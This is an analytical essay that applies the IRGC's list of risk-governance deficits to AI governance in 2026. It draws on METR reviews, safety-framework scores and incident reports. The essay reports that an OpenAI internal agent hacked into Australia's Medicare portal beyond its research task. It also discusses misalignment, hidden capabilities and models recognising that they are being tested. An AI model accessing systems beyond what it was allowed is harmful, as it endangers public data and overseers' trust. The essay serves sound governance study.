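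On the first definition, the risk is a possible event in the world, so it is natural to think the assessor is trying to find its true probability. Uncertainty is central to the second definition, and an assessor has to describe it as well as the possible harm. Aven has argued throughout his work that a probability is not enough to describe uncertainty, because it depends on background knowledge that may be poor. If two assessors both put the chance of an accident at 1%, one after studying thousands of similar machines and the other after guessing, a manager should treat their estimates very differently.

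This affects how an evaluator decides whether a deficit exists. For example, if a risk has a true probability, an assessor has deficit A2, on factual knowledge, when their estimate is far from it. If no true probability exists, the evaluator has to judge whether the assessor used the available knowledge properly and was open about its limits. In that case, an honest statement that nobody knows could be a better assessment than a precise figure.

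The IRGC does not seem to have published a direct reply, but it has a partial defence, since Florin and Xu point out that its 2005 definition was already meant to be broader than probability multiplied by severity. The IRGC later moved closer to Aven's position. Its page *What do we mean by 'Risk Governance'?* defines risk as "uncertainty about the consequences of an activity or event" that affects something people value. The page compares this definition with a 2018 international standard and does not show that Aven's article caused the change. The 23 deficits predate the new definition.

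### Why disputed probabilities matter for AI

Aven's objection is more serious for AI because there is so little experience for estimating the probability of the worst outcomes. Scientists studying BSE eventually had infected cattle to count, but nobody can count past AI catastrophes in the same way, so the estimates depend heavily on judgement. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, the experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends. These figures are useful evidence of how worried the experts are, but even if the experts agreed, the figures would still be judgements rather than measured frequencies.

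The difficulty is greatest for items that describe opposite errors. Suppose a government requires a modest safety test for new models. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the test is probably an under-reaction, and if it is one in a million, the test may be a waste of money. B1 covers both errors but doesn't help an evaluator choose between them when the probability is in dispute. The same applies to A1, where an evaluator has to decide whether someone has ignored a warning or exaggerated it.

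The people who know most about a risk may also have reasons to understate it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that frontier AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems as low. The participants discussed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independent models. But the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and a similar body for AI would face the same problem.

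The IRGC's wider framework offers a way to act without an agreed probability. Florin and Xu explain that it matches the strategy to the state of knowledge. Where data are lacking, managers should take precautions, keep important decisions reversible and make systems better able to withstand surprises. Where people disagree about values or about what the evidence means, managers should bring them together to discuss their differences. AI involves both problems, so a government may need both strategies at once.

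Aven's objection changes how to use the list for AI but does not make it useless. An evaluator should ask what evidence and assumptions lie behind a risk estimate and whether the assessor disclosed them. A developer has deficit A6 (misrepresenting information) when it calls a risk low while hiding how weak the evidence is, even if the risk later turns out to have been low. Other items hardly depend on the probability. An evaluator can find out whether a regulator enforces its own rules (B5) or has enough qualified staff to do so (B9) without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

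## What does the list find when applied to AI governance in 2026?

The seven diagnoses below are illustrative and are not the IRGC's own findings. They cover nine of the 23 deficits. "Present" means the evidence shows a deficit despite the best defence, "partial" means it shows a deficit in only part of the task, and "unclear" means the evidence is not enough to decide. Much of the evidence concerns two frontier AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and other developers may do better or worse.

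### Warnings and responses (A1 and B1)

One check is whether the people responsible notice the first signs of harm and respond in proportion. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body the same day.

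OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach (A1) and at least another 29 to report it (B1). The two delays need different remedies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Such penalties might have shortened the second delay but not the first, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Noticing the breach sooner would have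 required better monitoring of agents while they work.

In OpenAI's defence, it found the breach itself, reported it and offered to brief the agency. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first. But Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that OpenAI conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, which leaves little to dispute about B1.

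One incident cannot show how common such delays are, but many countries also lack a system for collecting reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) graded 24 countries on their readiness to govern AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only six reached the top two of five grades for incident reporting, compared with 16 for monitoring risk signals. The top two reporting grades require an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and published records of authorities handling real cases.

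The low figure may exaggerate the problem. A "No" on any point means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they did not count general cybersecurity rules. A country whose cybersecurity agency handles AI incidents well could therefore get a low grade. But the Medicare case is a reason not to rely on general channels, because OpenAI emailed one and nobody read the message until the next day. The deficit affects both detection and response.

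### Knowledge of the risk (A2)

The second check is whether anyone knows enough about the likelihood of a catastrophe from misalignment, which is when an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models probably had no strong covert capabilities, that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

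METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

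So Anthropic may have reached the right conclusion without enough evidence for it. This matters because a reassurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already made a similar criticism of the company's February 2026 report, finding that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

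Anthropic's best defence is that it is open about what it doesn't know. In its August report, it acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and may recognise more often that they are being tested. On Aven's view of risk, an honest account of uncertainty can be a good assessment. The October review was also "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company may have had evidence that the reviewers did not see. This defence helps against a charge of misrepresentation (A6), but the facts are still missing, so A2 is present, although the gap is as much in the science as in Anthropic's work.

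### Who takes part (A4)

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them. This mismatch is not itself a deficit. Airline passengers also depend on engineers and regulators. A4 would apply if assessors left out people, such as users, whose knowledge or values they needed.

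Public rules provide the best evidence of wide participation. The European Commission said in July 2025 that 13 independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups. In the World Internet Conference assessment, nearly 40% of countries had relatively stable arrangements for public participation, but that indicator combines consultations with risk advisories, complaint channels and programmes to teach people about AI. Neither figure shows whether comments changed a decision.

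Much less is known about decisions inside companies, such as whether to release a model or pause its development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the companies' safety policies often do not make clear who has the final say, let alone whom that person consults. The judgement on A4 is unclear. To settle it, an evaluator would need to trace what happened to particular objections from users or the public.

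### Rapid change (A8)

Few things governments regulate change as quickly as AI. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025, according to the news outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, the best score on a revised version of the tier reached 97.6%. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if a rule took two years to draft and adopt, agents would by then be able to complete tasks about 11 times as long as when drafting began.

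Speed makes this deficit more likely but does not prove it, because A8 concerns noticing a change too late. The best case against a deficit is that people are watching closely. Epoch AI publishes the scores, many governments monitor AI risks, and METR has examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A mathematics score is also weak evidence of how a model will affect a hospital or a labour market.

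It is less certain that institutions recognise what a change means for risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if informed people cannot agree, months later, whether it has been crossed. Developers also mostly watch for known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored above 10% on processes for finding new ones. The deficit is partial, because institutions notice new capabilities quickly but are slower to recognise their consequences for risk.

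### Organisational capacity (B9)

The same study has the most detailed scores on whether developers are organised well enough to manage their risks. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared each developer's published safety policy with 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% if it covers the practice partially and in little detail, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

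The median score on risk governance was 20%, with scores ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would reach 75%, so companies could close much of the gap by copying what their competitors already do.

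These scores measure what companies have written down. A well-staffed company with a brief policy would score badly, while another could make promises and break them. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing the model and its tests), despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and the industries it is based on had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the policy of G42, which came second on risk governance with 38%, so that result deserves some caution.

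The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed, and SaferAI does not seem to have published newer scores on the same criteria. The closest recent evidence is from Saeri and colleagues, who searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies. Of the general-purpose AI developers among them, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange. A company may also prepare for a risk without mentioning it in public.

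Governments have capacity problems too. Only seven of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment had relatively stable arrangements for organising and funding AI governance. After the Medicare breach, the professional body for Australia's technology workers asked where the government would find people able to test AI models. The judgement on B9 is partial because, although the weaknesses on paper are clear, it is unclear how much capacity governments have in practice.

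### Conflicting roles (B10 and B12)

A developer that judges whether its own model is safe has a conflict of interest, because it also wants to sell that model. Outside assessors might make up for this. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

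These arrangements are the best argument that there is no deficit, and the first results show both their value and their limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk and say whether these depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the earlier misalignment review but redacted nothing, probably because those reviewers had seen much less. More access gives assessors better evidence, but also more that they can't publish, so readers have to take more on trust.

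Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay predates the October terms, but Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority under them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

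Britain's agriculture ministry, which promoted farming while policing food safety during the BSE crisis, is an imperfect comparison for an AI developer such as Anthropic. Both had reasons to reassure the public, but the ministry was a public authority with power over a whole industry, whereas Anthropic is closer to one of the feed producers. Manufacturers routinely test their own products, which is acceptable when an independent authority can check the results and act on them. Britain could move food safety to a new agency, but taking the assessment away from a developer would not help much if no independent authority existed to take it over. The ministry also kept data from outside scientists for years, while Anthropic has given outsiders access.

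The comparison may fit governments better. Australia intends its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, but the institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which is also responsible for supporting industry. The government plans a separate regulator, which could reduce this conflict.

B10 is present because the checks on developers still depend largely on their consent. It is unclear whether B12, misjudging what kind of conflict exists, is present. The dispute over redactions seems to be mostly about commercial secrets, and negotiation could settle it, for example by letting a public body see the evidence in confidence.

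### The race between developers (B11)

With AI, the shared resource at risk is the time society has to prepare for more dangerous systems. A company that slows down bears the losses alone, while everyone benefits, including competitors that do not slow down.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of a six-week delay. The estimate depends on the assumptions of the model behind it, and it omits any benefit from the security and alignment work Anthropic wanted the time for. But if it is roughly right, one company acting alone can do little to slow the field.

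The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered racing between developers or states one of the most severe AI risks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, they no longer put it above 10%, which suggests they think the risk can be reduced. Yet almost none of the companies that Saeri and colleagues examined mentioned it. Some developers' safety policies measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to lag.

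The best argument against a deficit is that developers understand the problem and are looking for a solution. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

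Frontier AI resembles the North Sea herring fishery in having a few well-funded companies, which should make an agreement easier. But regulators could set and enforce a herring quota in tonnes, whereas AI has no agreed unit for a quota and no authority over all developers. The deficit is present, and AI governance mainly lacks the tools to address it rather than an understanding of the problem.

### Is AI over-regulated?

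The Australian response may be an over-reaction, which the list also counts as a failure. After an incident with minor direct effects, the government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider new criminal penalties. One suggested offence would apply to companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The EU's code and a California law also require developers to produce safety policies, so a company may have to document similar safeguards for several authorities. If such duties delay useful products or favour large companies that can afford lawyers, they do harm that safety statistics will not show.

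On the other side, Albanese argued that a similar incident elsewhere could have more serious consequences, which is a reason to learn from a near miss. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation. Only five of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment were graded as having relatively stable arrangements for controlling the deployment of AI, which requires evidence that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system. Light rules can also be effective. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. However, emissions are easier to count than AI risks.

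None of this evidence compares the costs of AI rules with their benefits, so it is unclear whether the rules are an over-reaction. Both errors may also occur at once. In the same assessment, 16 countries did well on setting standards and only six on incident reporting, so a government could require too much paperwork from companies and still learn too little about what goes wrong.

### Summary of the judgements

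| Deficit | Main evidence | Best case for no deficit | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1, early warnings | OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice a breach and at least 29 more to report it | OpenAI found and reported it, and the direct effects were minor | Present |
| A2, factual knowledge | METR found Anthropic's report inadequate for ruling out misalignment | METR agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic listed its uncertainties | Present |
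| A4, stakeholders | Little is known about who influences companies' decisions | Wide consultation on the EU's code | Unclear |
| A8, rapid change | METR thought models might already have crossed a warning threshold | Outsiders track new capabilities closely | Partial |
| B9, organisational capacity | Median score of 20% on risk governance | The scores cover written policies, not practice | Partial |
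| B10 and B12, conflicting roles | Developers judge their own models and can redact outside assessments | Assessors have deep access and can publish their conclusions | B10 present, B12 unclear |
| B11, commons problems | A six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only days | Developers are discussing shared limits | Present |
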